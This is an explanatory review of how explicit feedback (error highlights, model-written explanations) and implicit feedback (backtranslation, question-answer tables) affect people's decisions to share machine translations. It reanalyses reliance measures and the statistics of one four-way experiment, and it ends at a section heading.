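# Explicit and implicit feedback in AI-assisted decisions: when explanations and error highlights help people judge model output, and when other support helps more

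## The decision, the two kinds of feedback, and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. In machine translation, that person often can't judge the output. For example, someone who reads English but no Spanish can translate a health notice into Spanish, but must then decide whether to send it, drop it, or escalate it to someone who reads both languages, without being able to check the Spanish. Researchers have tried to help by adding feedback to the output. Explicit feedback gives an assessment of the output, for example by highlighting an error or explaining in writing what is wrong. Implicit feedback gives the person something to compare or check, such as a translation of the Spanish back into English, without assessing the output.

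The decision comes up in settings where mistakes can cause harm, such as hospitals. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, worked with 65 English-speaking physicians, nearly a third of whom said they used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions (the sheets patients take home from hospital). They cite a 2019 evaluation of such translations in which 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones carried a risk of clinically significant harm. At these rates, sending a translation is nearly always the right choice, but the decision is still difficult because the harmful ones look just like the rest. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which users disliked having software withhold doubtful translations and preferred warnings and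 guidance.

### How people judge a translation unaided

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., in which 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building to find something she had lost. Each visitor read four Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, picked which of two photographs showed the place, and rated their confidence. The first and last translations were correct and the middle two were faulty. Some faults damaged the English without affecting the choice of photograph ("I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol"). Others changed the meaning, and for one group of visitors the change pointed to the wrong photograph. For example, a sentence about stepping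 on letters and signs described a decorated floor, but it was translated as an instruction to write them, which matched a photograph of sticky notes on a wall.

The 36 visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed every type of error, while the 353 with some Spanish noticed only the damaged English. The 63 with no Spanish rated faulty translations no differently from correct ones, even when the English was damaged, although English speakers in a pre-test could spot those errors from the English alone. With only 63 people spread over three error types, the study could have missed a modest difference. When the error pointed to the wrong photograph, visitors with little or no Spanish made the wrong choice more often, but their confidence did not vary with the type of error.

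Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language go along with bad translations because they can't assess them and have nothing else to go on, not because they believe them. The study's design pushed visitors somewhat toward going along, since they had to pick a photograph and could neither decline nor ask anyone. But the strategies visitors reported fit the explanation. Those who met the misleading errors, and lost points to them, were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but without good Spanish, comparing the two did not prevent their mistakes. The sender of a translated health notice is in a worse position, because they can't see even broken grammar in a language they don't know, while the museum visitors were at least reading a translation into a language they knew.

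### Four kinds of feedback on one sentence

In a made-up example, the English source is "Most children with this infection have mild symptoms." The Spanish translation is "La mayoría de los niños con esta infección presentan síntomas graves", where *graves* means "severe".

| Feedback | Kind | What the sender would see |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlight | Explicit | The Spanish sentence, with *graves* marked as a critical error |
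| Written explanation | Explicit | "The translation calls the symptoms severe, but the original calls them mild. This changes the medical meaning." |
| Backtranslation | Implicit | "Most children with this infection have severe symptoms." |
| Question-answer table | Implicit | How serious are most children's symptoms? From the English: mild. From the backtranslated Spanish: severe. |

Highlights usually come from quality estimation, which automatically scores a translation or marks its errors without a human reference translation. For the question-answer table, a language model writes questions from the source text and answers them once from the source and once from the backtranslation. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) sorts the four kinds of feedback this way and compares all of them in one experiment.

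The highlight and the explanation each give the sender a model's assessment of the translation, and she has to decide whether to believe it. With the backtranslation, she has to notice for herself that "mild" has become "severe", and consider that the Spanish may have been fine and the mistake introduced when it was translated back into English.

None of the four is a verdict, meaning the AI's own conclusion on the question the person must decide (here, whether the notice is safe to send). A translation can contain a real error, such as a misplaced comma, and still be safe to send. In practice, though, a highlight labelled "critical" comes very close to a verdict, and colouring the mismatched answers in a question-answer table is already partly an assessment.

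### Scoring the decisions

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following advice or feedback when it is wrong. Under-reliance is failing to use advice or feedback that would have led to the right decision. Researchers need to know the right answer to count any of these, so in the translation studies, bilingual annotators label each translation beforehand.

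The simplest score is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that match the labels. For $N$ decisions, where $d_i$ is the person's decision and $g_i$ the label:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i = g_i]$$

Confidence-weighted accuracy adds the person's stated confidence $c_i$, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i = g_i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

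Mehandru and colleagues took this score from a 1965 paper on educational testing, and Ki and colleagues took it from them. It runs from −1 (always wrong and very confident) to +1 (always right and very confident). Five invented decisions show how it works:

| Right answer | Decision | Confidence | Contribution to CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | 4 | +0.8 |
| Get it reviewed | Send | 5 | −1.0 |
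| Send | Send | 3 | +0.6 |
| Get it reviewed | Get it reviewed | 2 | +0.4 |
| Send | Get it reviewed | 2 | −0.4 |

Three of the five decisions are right, so accuracy is 0.6. The contributions add up to 0.4, and dividing by five gives a confidence-weighted accuracy of 0.08. If the person had sent the second translation with a confidence of 1 instead of 5, accuracy would still be 0.6, but confidence-weighted accuracy would be 0.24.

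Mehandru and colleagues chose the score because it combines accurate decisions and well-calibrated confidence in one number, but it rewards calibration only in part. Someone whose chance of being right is $p$ and who reports confidence $c$ has an expected score of $(2p-1)\,c/5$. If $p is even slightly above one half, the expected score rises with $c$, so a person who is 55% sure does best by reporting a 5. Feedback that only makes people feel surer can therefore raise confidence-weighted accuracy without improving any decisions, as long as they are right more often than not. For this reason, studies that use the score should also report plain accuracy.

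### Relying on the output and relying on the feedback

The sender can rely too much or too little on either the translation or the feedback, and one overall figure for "over-reliance" can blur the two. If the Spanish correctly has *leves* ("mild") but the quality estimation system highlights the word anyway, and she discards the translation, she has over-relied on the feedback and under-relied on the translation. If the Spanish wrongly has *graves*, as in the original example, but the system highlights nothing and she sends the notice, she has over-relied on both.

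In practice, feedback can approve bad output and flag good output. Mehandru and colleagues turned quality estimation scores into three labels and checked them against bilingual physicians' judgments of 28 translated sentences. Of the 13 translations the physicians judged inadequate, 4 had the top label, which described the meaning as consistent with the source. Of the 15 they judged adequate, 1 had the lowest label. A doctor who always followed the top and bottom labels would have shared those 4 inadequate translations and withheld the adequate one.

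Common measures of reliance ignore the quality of the feedback. Ki and colleagues asked people to decide before and after seeing feedback. They counted a change from a right decision to a wrong one as over-reliance, and a wrong decision that stayed wrong as under-reliance. If a sender wrongly plans to send a bad translation, sees a message that the AI found no errors, and keeps to her plan, she counts as under-relying even though she did what the feedback suggested. This method measures reasonably well whether feedback helped or hurt, but it is a poor measure of how much people trusted it.

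The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately measured people's use of an AI system's advice, its explanations, and the underlying evidence. People who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425) and used its explanations somewhat more (0.26), but they used the evidence less. Although these are only correlations, they are enough to rule out treating one kind of reliance as a stand-in for the others.

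### Following more often versus choosing better

Accuracy also doesn't separate adherence, which is how often people follow the AI, from discrimination, which is how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice. This is easiest to see when the AI gives yes-or-no advice. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people 12 loan applications with advice that was right on 8. Someone who follows the advice 8 times could get all 12 right by overriding the four wrong recommendations, or only 4 right by overriding four correct ones, with the same adherence either way.

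The reverse also happens: accuracy moves while discrimination stands still. Let $A$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $h$ the rate at which people follow right advice, and $o$ the rate at which they override wrong advice. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = A\,h + (1-A)\,o$$

Suppose people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, without checking its output more closely. Then $h$ rises by some amount $\delta$, $o$ falls by the same amount, and accuracy changes by $(2A-1)\,\delta$. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a ten-point increase in following it raises accuracy by five points.

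*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case from an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the AI's separate assessments from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation for each assessment and for the overall advice. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, so the fuller display appears to have helped.

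| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People with the fuller display followed right advice more often, but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% of the time, against 56.2% without it). The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of discrimination, was 12.8 points with the fuller display and 11.6 without it. The increase in following wrong advice is less certain than the increase in following right advice, because the differences across all four conditions of the experiment on wrong-advice trials were within the range of chance. Either way, there is no sign that people got better at spotting bad advice. If the AI were right only 25% of the time, the same rates in the formula would give an accuracy of about 46% with the fuller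 display and 50% without it. In the experiment, both groups did worse than the 75% they would have reached by following the AI every time, so neither achieved complementarity, in which a human and an AI together decide better than either does alone.

That last result exposes an oddity in the usual definitions. A team that does worse than its AI seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers go through such experiments case by case, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve the contradiction by splitting the loss in two. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the AI's answer differs from her own:

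$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

People over-rely if their $\gamma$ is higher than that of a decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information, and under-rely if it is lower. Any loss not due to a wrong reliance level is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 and the person on the other 30. Using clues in the questions, a careful reader could sort them into 60 on which the AI is right 54 times and 40 on which it is right only 16 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 60 and her own answer on the 40, and gets 78 right. Someone who follows the AI on 60 questions chosen at random can expect to get 54 right. Her reliance level matches the ideal, so the whole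 loss of 24 correct answers is discrimination loss. If she instead follows the AI on 80 questions chosen at random, she can expect to get 62 right. Her accuracy rises even though she now over-relies on the AI and is no better at choosing when to follow it.

These tools are poorly suited to implicit feedback. A backtranslation gives no advice to follow, so $\gamma$ has no meaning. Researchers can instead report accuracy separately for good and bad translations, which shows whether people are choosing better or have just become more trusting or more cautious. Using equal numbers of good and bad translations, as Ki and colleagues did, also helps, because people who accept every translation or reject every translation then score only 50%.

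### How far the definitions vary

Researchers disagree about whether the outcome should determine if reliance was appropriate. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible, but under the usual definition it is inappropriate in the one case in 100,000 where the AI errs. Fok and Weld call that definition outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. For a sender who is close to guessing, the strategy-graded definition would favour following even fairly weak feedback. It is harder to apply in an experiment, though, because someone has to estimate how well the person and the AI would each have performed.

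Among studies that do grade by outcome, the labels still differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, sifted 729 search results down to 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and found three views in use. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the AI's advice. Ten took the "appropriateness" view, which also requires the person's first decision and looks only at cases where it differed from the advice. Two took the "dominance" view, which looks at whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. The same behaviour can get three quite different names:

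| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The views differ most on the top row. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that this row is left out because, if the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just held the same opinion. The same paper calls the bottom row "over-reliance", so the names vary even within one view. The middle row is the strangest, because a change of mind that everyone else would approve of is classed as over-reliance, though a beneficial kind.

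The measures vary just as much. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance (trusting the model too much) and only 8 under-reliance (trusting it too little). Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean accuracy, and explain it by separating cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

The denominator of a reliance measure matters more than its name. Suppose, in another invented case, that a person makes 100 decisions and the AI is wrong on 25 of them. She ends up with the AI's wrong answer 15 times, 10 because she already had that answer and 5 because she gave up a right one. Her first answer differed from the AI's on 40 of the 100 decisions, and she never abandoned a right answer when the AI was right. If over-reliance is the share of wrong advice she accepted, it is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis describe it in their text as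 accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix divides the number of right answers she gave up by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Ki and colleagues divide by all decisions, which gives 5 out of 100, or 5%.

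## Four kinds of feedback compared in one translation experiment

Ki and colleagues tested error highlights, written explanations, backtranslations and question-answer tables on the same 20 sentences. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to share it with a neighbour who reads only Spanish. For each sentence, they saw the English and a Spanish translation, chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same sentence with feedback, and made the choice and rated their confidence again. Each participant got one kind of feedback throughout, chosen at random.

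The researchers screened 165 people and invited the 98 who read English easily and knew little or no Spanish. Of the 73 who finished, one failed both attention checks, which left 72 participants, 18 for each kind of feedback. Each group made 360 decisions without feedback and 360 with it. Everyone earned $5 for about 15 minutes' work, and the 25 people whose accuracy was above 70% earned another $2.

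The screening admitted people at the two lowest of five Spanish proficiency levels. The average was 1.83, so about five in six participants had picked the higher of the two (able to read some words and very simple sentences). Before any feedback, participants chose to share 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

The experiment used human translations of COVID-19 announcements from the travel guide Wikivoyage, many with planted errors, rather than real machine output. Five bilingual annotators labelled 40 of these, and the researchers kept 10 good and 10 bad ones on which agreement was high. The annotators agreed unanimously on the good ones, but agreement on the bad ones averaged four out of five, so one annotator in five would have shared the typical "bad" translation. Five of the good translations had a harmless flaw (a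 synonym, a change of word order or a spelling mistake). Nine of the bad ones had a critical error, usually an altered meaning, and the tenth had a changed intensifier. To score well, participants had to accept translations with small flaws and reject those with serious ones.

The quality estimation system behind the highlights marked an average of 1.43 stretches of text per sentence, using different colours for minor, major and critical errors. If it found nothing, participants saw a message that the AI had detected no errors. Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, wrote an explanation of about 46 words for each translation. Google Translate produced the backtranslations. Each question-answer table had two or three questions, with matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue.

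### What each group gained

| Feedback | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence-weighted accuracy before | Confidence-weighted accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Explanations | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.232 | 0.353 |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.188 | 0.388 |
| Question-answer tables | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.282 | 0.488 |

Every group improved, and the groups ranked in the same order on both measures after feedback. Even with the tables, people got nearly one decision in four wrong. Another 18 people judged the sentences twice without feedback, and their accuracy went from 0.613 to 0.605, so seeing each sentence twice doesn't explain the improvement.

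Ki and colleagues report gains of 9.31% for explanations, 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for tables, all statistically significant, and no significant gain for highlights. These percentages are relative to each group's starting accuracy. Going from 0.603 to 0.716 is a relative gain of 18.7%, but it amounts to 11.3 more right decisions in every hundred. In percentage points, the gains were 5.4 for highlights, 5.9 for explanations, 11.3 for backtranslation and 10.6 for tables. (The paper also gives an average gain of 8.32%, which *is* in points. That is why it is lower than every one of the relative gains.)

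The gains from highlights and explanations differ by only half a point, although the paper's summary is that everything except highlights significantly improved decisions. The larger gap is between explicit feedback, with gains of 5 or 6 points, and implicit feedback, with gains of about 11.

The paper also reads too much into its confidence results. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose by 15.3 points on average and plain accuracy by 8.3, and Ki and colleagues conclude that feedback does more for accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence than for accuracy alone. But the weighted score's scale is twice as long as the accuracy scale, so correcting one decision at full confidence moves the weighted score twice as far. If everyone had always reported full confidence, an 8.3-point gain in accuracy would have raised the weighted score by 16.6 points, more than the rise they found, so the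 larger rise is not evidence of better calibration.

### Which decisions people changed

An appendix to the paper gives the number of decisions with each outcome. Accuracies calculated from these counts differ from the published ones by less than a percentage point in each group.

| Feedback | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Net gain | Share of changes that were for the better |
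|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 52 of 144 (36%) | 36 of 216 (17%) | 16 | 59% |
| Explanations | 69 of 134 (51%) | 48 of 226 (21%) | 21 | 59% |
| Backtranslation | 68 of 144 (47%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 42 | 72% |
| Question-answer tables | 68 of 123 (55%) | 28 of 237 (12%) | 40 | 71% |

People with explanations corrected their mistakes nearly as often as people with tables, but they improved less overall because they changed more right decisions to wrong ones (48, compared with 28 for tables). These reversals, the paper's measure of over-reliance, made up 13.3% of all decisions with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with tables and 7.2% with backtranslation.

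The explanations group changed its decisions most often, 117 times, and the highlights group least often, 88 times, compared with 94 for backtranslation and 96 for tables. Ki and colleagues' statement that explicit feedback prompted more changes of mind is therefore true of explanations but not of highlights. Explicit and implicit feedback differ much more clearly in the share of changes that were for the better, shown in the last column of the table. This was 59% in both explicit groups and a little over 70% in both implicit groups. Changes made at random would have been right only 34% to 40% of the time, since that was the share of first decisions that were wrong. So all four kinds of feedback contained something useful, and people with implicit feedback were better at choosing which decisions to revise.

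### Explanations made people more cautious

Splitting the counts by translation quality shows where the explanations lost ground. Each group judged about 180 good and 180 bad translations.

| Feedback | Good translations shared, before and after | Bad translations shared, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 133, then 136 | 95, then 82 |
| Explanations | 131, then 124 | 85, then 57 |
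| Backtranslation | 125, then 146 | 89, then 68 |
| Question-answer tables | 139, then 152 | 83, then 56 |

Explanations did as well as the tables on bad translations, cutting the number shared by 28, compared with 27 for the tables. The published accuracies on bad translations are 0.681 for explanations, 0.687 for tables, 0.622 for backtranslation and 0.546 for highlights (barely better than chance). Confidence-weighted accuracy follows the same pattern, at 0.323 for explanations, 0.335 for tables, 0.210 for backtranslation and 0.069 for highlights. If the only goal were to stop bad translations, explanations would arguably rank second.

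The difference comes entirely from the good translations. After reading an explanation, people abandoned 48 right decisions, 31 of which were decisions to share a good translation. They switched from review to sharing on another 24 good translations, for a net loss of 7 right decisions, while the tables group had a net gain of 13.

The explanations group shared 216 translations before feedback and 181 after it. The backtranslation group shared 214 both times, but the second set contained 21 more good translations and 21 fewer bad ones. This group got better at telling good translations from bad ones, with no overall shift towards trust or caution.

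Ki and colleagues suggest that people were generally more likely to reverse a decision to share than a decision to ask for review. In their data, this was true only of the group given explanations, which reversed 35% of decisions to share and 28% of decisions to ask for review. The other three groups reversed decisions to ask for review at a higher rate than decisions to share.

One likely reason explanations made people cautious is that Llama 3 was told to evaluate the quality of the translation in under three sentences, but not that small flaws were acceptable. Half of the good translations had a small flaw, so a correct explanation could point out some awkward word order, and a reader with no Spanish would have little basis for deciding that it didn't matter. The other possibility is that Llama 3 criticised translations that had nothing wrong with them. The published counts don't separate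 flawed from flawless good translations, so it's unclear which happened more.

By rough measures in another appendix, the feedback was right on 9 of the 20 sentences for highlights, 10 for explanations, 11 for backtranslation and 9 for tables. People in every group were right more often than their feedback; those with tables got about 15 of 20 right. Either the measures miss much of what the feedback conveyed or people combined it with their own judgment, and probably both. Highlights and tables scored the same on these measures, so the measures don't explain why the tables group finished 12 points ahead of the highlights group.

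### What the caution would cost in ordinary use

Half of the translations in the experiment were bad. Far fewer would be bad in ordinary use, so if people treated good and bad translations as they did in the experiment, mistakes about good translations would count for much more. Mehandru and colleagues cite an 8% rate of potentially harmful sentences for Chinese discharge instructions. At that rate, 80 of 1,000 sentences would be bad.

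| Feedback | Bad translations shared, before and after | Good translations held for review, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 43, then 37 | 248, then 233 |
| Explanations | 38, then 25 | 250, then 286 |
| Backtranslation | 40, then 30 | 281, then 174 |
| Question-answer tables | 37, then 25 | 206, then 139 |

With explanations, overall accuracy would fall from about 71% to 69%, because the extra good translations people held back would outnumber the extra bad ones they stopped. The break-even point is one bad translation in five, and explanations raise accuracy only when the share of bad translations is higher than that.

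Stopping each bad translation would take about three extra reviews. That may still be worthwhile for a hospital with a bilingual nurse on the ward, but perhaps not for a volunteer who is translating notices for a neighbour and has nobody to ask. The projection is also uncertain, because the loss on good translations was only 7 decisions in 180, which could easily be chance, and because people who see mostly good translations may react differently to a warning.

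### How firm the ranking is

Before seeing any feedback, the tables group was already 6.6 points more accurate than the highlights group. With 18 people per group, a gap that size is unsurprising even under random assignment. But Ki and colleagues compare the groups on their accuracy *after* feedback, so the initial gap favours the tables. They report that the initial gap in confidence-weighted accuracy was statistically significant.

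Comparing gains removes it:

$$(0.765 - 0.659) - (0.647 - 0.593) = 0.106 - 0.054 = 0.052$$

The tables' lead over highlights falls from 11.8 points to 5.2, and their lead over explanations from 7.2 to 4.7. Backtranslation, which started low, ends up slightly ahead of the tables, but this doesn't show that it is better, because a group with more initial mistakes has more to correct. The tables removed 33% of initial mistakes, backtranslation 29%, explanations 16% and highlights 11%. The experiment gives no good reason to rank the tables above backtranslation, and Ki and colleagues also found no significant difference between them. The tables also took nearly three times as long to generate.

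A second problem concerns how much data there really was. If a group's 360 decisions were all independent, the standard error of the tables group's accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.765 \times 0.235}{360}} \approx 0.022$$

which is exactly the figure the paper prints. The printed standard error for backtranslation, 0.025, is also close to what this formula gives. For explanations, the main text has 0.042, but an appendix has 0.024, which again matches 360 independent decisions. The decisions weren't independent, though, because 18 people made 20 each. Someone who is unusually careful, or who remembers more school Spanish, will tend to be right on many of her 20 sentences.

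The paper's appendix also prints 95% intervals for each group, and these are much wider. The one for assisted accuracy with tables runs from 0.683 to 0.847, nearly twice the width that a standard error of 0.022 implies. An approximate interval for the difference between two groups follows from the half-widths $h_1$ and $h_2$ of their separate intervals, as $\pm\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$. Applied to the five comparisons that Ki and colleagues report as significant, it gives:

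| Comparison after feedback | Measure | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables over highlights | Accuracy | 0.118 | 0.002 to 0.234 |
| Tables over explanations | Accuracy | 0.072 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Tables over highlights | Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.249 | 0.03 to 0.46 |
| Tables over explanations | Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.135 | −0.06 to 0.33 |
| Backtranslation over highlights | Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.149 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

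Only the tables' lead over highlights stays clear of zero, and on accuracy it does so by a hair, before any correction for making several comparisons at once. About half of that lead was there before anyone saw feedback. The tables' lead over explanations could be nothing at all. (Backtranslation's accuracy is missing from this check because the paper prints the tables' interval in its place.)

Ki and colleagues ran these comparisons with a mixed-effects model, which can account for differences between people, so their tests may use information that the intervals don't include. But with any model, a comparison between groups relies on 18 people per group, and their reported significance levels look too strong for their intervals.

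The before-and-after comparisons are more reliable because they compare each person's judgments with their own earlier ones. For backtranslation and tables, changes for the better outnumber changes for the worse by well over two to one, which is very unlikely to be chance. The results for explanations and highlights are less clear. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 69 to 48 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 52 to 36 about 11%. Neither result is strong, and the difference between them is too small to justify calling one kind of feedback effective and the other not.

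The best evidence for implicit feedback comes from pooling the groups, which doubles the numbers. With implicit feedback (backtranslation or tables), 136 of 190 changes were for the better (72%), compared with 121 of 205 (59%) with explicit feedback (highlights or explanations). If the changes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred experiments. They weren't fully independent, so chance would probably produce such a gap more often than that. Still, on these 20 sentences, people very likely made better revisions with implicit feedback than with explicit feedback, though it is much less certain which single kind worked best.

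### What participants thought of the feedback

After the task, participants rated how much mental burden the feedback caused (1 to 7), how helpful it was (1 to 5), and whether they would use it again (1 to 5). Ki and colleagues treat the last rating as a measure of trust.

| Feedback | Mental burden | Helpfulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 4.94 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Explanations | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
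| Backtranslation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question-answer tables | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.22 |

Participants rated highlights as more tiring and less helpful than the other three kinds of feedback, but the ratings don't separate those three. In their abstract, Ki and colleagues credit implicit feedback, and the tables in particular, with the best ratings on all three questions. However, the tables are in a three-way tie on helpfulness, and they lead explanations by only 0.11 on trust and 0.06 on mental burden. With 18 people in a group, two people choosing "very likely" instead of "likely" would produce the trust lead, and one person moving one step on the scale would produce the other.

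People found explanations exactly as helpful as backtranslations and tables, but explanations improved people's accuracy only about half as much. A product team that chose among the three by surveying users would miss this difference.

### Whether explicitness made the difference

Ki and colleagues attribute the results to how explicit the feedback was, but the four kinds of feedback also differed in other ways. The highlights appeared only on the Spanish text, so a participant could see that a word was marked as a critical error without knowing what it meant or what it should have been. One participant wrote that highlights could help only people "who already know Spanish". Others were happier with the highlights because they showed where the problems were, though participants without Spanish couldn't do much with that information.

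The explanations are also explicit feedback, but they were in English, and people did much better on bad translations with them than with highlights (0.681 against 0.546). So being explicit can't fully explain why the highlights did worse. Much of the problem was probably that people couldn't read them. The comparison of 59% and 72% above pools highlights with explanations, so it can't separate the effect of explicit feedback from the effect of feedback people can't read.

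Conversely, the tables were mostly implicit feedback but had an explicit element. They marked differing answers in blue, which did part of the comparison for the reader. One participant wrote, "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again," and another liked the colours because they showed whether the answers were similar. The software compared the wording of the answers, not their meaning, so a blue pair could be a harmless paraphrase, and the reader still had to judge whether a mismatch mattered. Still, like an error highlight, the colour showed people where to look, but in a language they could read.

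Comparing explanations with backtranslation is therefore the cleanest test of the idea, because both were in English and neither used colour. The explanations group gained 5.9 points and the backtranslation group 11.3. With explanations, 59% of changes were for the better, compared with 72% with backtranslation. This favours implicit feedback, and some of the comments suggest a reason. One participant liked the explanations because they "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People with backtranslations described comparing the two English texts to see whether the meaning had survived. Someone who treats an explanation as the answer can misjudge the translation when the explanation is wrong, or when it correctly identifies a flaw but leaves out whether the flaw matters.

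Even this test has two weaknesses. The quality of the explanations depended on one model from 2024, Llama 3, and in the paper's own worked example it catches only one of the translation's two errors. Models have improved a lot since then. A current one might well write explanations that miss fewer errors and separate serious errors from trivial ones, which could close the gap while keeping the feedback just as explicit. A better model would also improve the tables, since Llama 3 wrote their questions and answers, but it would help less with backtranslation, where people do the comparing themselves.

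The test sentences probably also suited the implicit feedback. Most of the bad ones were fluent human translations with a planted error. Translated back into English, such a sentence tends to differ from the original only where the error was planted, which makes the difference very easy to spot. Real machine translations may be awkward in several places at once, and then the reader has to pick out the dangerous difference from several harmless ones. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) had introduced both the collection of planted errors and the question-answer method behind the tables, so the tables were also tested on the kinds of error their designers had in mind. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may not capture the variety of natural ones, and that one language pair and one subject are a narrow base.

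They also point out that the experiment concerns only the sender. For the Spanish-speaking neighbour who receives the notice, a backtranslation into English would be useless, explanations would have to be in Spanish, and highlights would mark text she can read.

Highlights on text the sender of a translation can read might also work better, but no group in this experiment saw them. The closest test is in *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), where 45 people, most of them proficient in English, decided which English translations of French speech a professional needed to redo. Highlighting errors in the English made their decisions more accurate. But Han and colleagues found that people relied on the highlights too heavily to learn where the system tends to fail, and that they learned more from transcripts of the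 French, which contain no assessment of the translation.

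## Error highlights

An error highlight shows where a translation may be wrong, but not what is wrong or how to fix it. Participants in the four-way experiment couldn't read the marked text, but most research on highlights is about people who can, such as professional translators, programmers and chatbot users. The benefits are inconsistent even for them.

### Two ways to generate highlights

One way to produce error highlights is to train a model on errors that people have marked. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) describe a widely used model of this kind. They trained it first on about a million translations that people had scored for overall quality, and then on 176,000 examples, including many in which professional translators had marked each error and its severity. Such collections contain few critical errors, so the researchers added artificial ones, for example by replacing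 a translation with a random sentence.

To mark a new translation, xCOMET processes it together with the source text and gives each word fragment one of four labels: OK, minor, major or critical. Neighbouring fragments with error labels form one highlight, which takes the severity of its worst fragment. A formula then turns the highlights into a score between 0 and 1, where each $c$ is the number of highlights of that severity:

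$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{c_{\text{minor}} + 5\,c_{\text{major}} + 10\,c_{\text{critical}}}{25}\right)$$

If xCOMET marks *graves* as critical in the notice about mild symptoms and marks nothing else, the score is 0.6.

The other way needs no human annotations, because it uses the translation model's own probabilities. A translation model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, computed these probabilities ten times for the same translation, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much they varied. For token $y_t$ in a translation of source $x$, the uncertainty is

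$$u_t = \operatorname{Var}_{k=1,\dots,10}\left[\log p_k(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\right]$$

If *niños* gets a probability of about 0.95 every time while *graves* varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the method marks *graves*. The method requires running the translation model itself, so a developer can't use it with a closed translation service.

Both methods highlight text without comparing the translation with a correct one. xCOMET marks text that resembles errors in its training data, and the uncertainty method marks text where the translation model is uncertain, which can happen just because two synonyms both fit.

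### False alarms and misses

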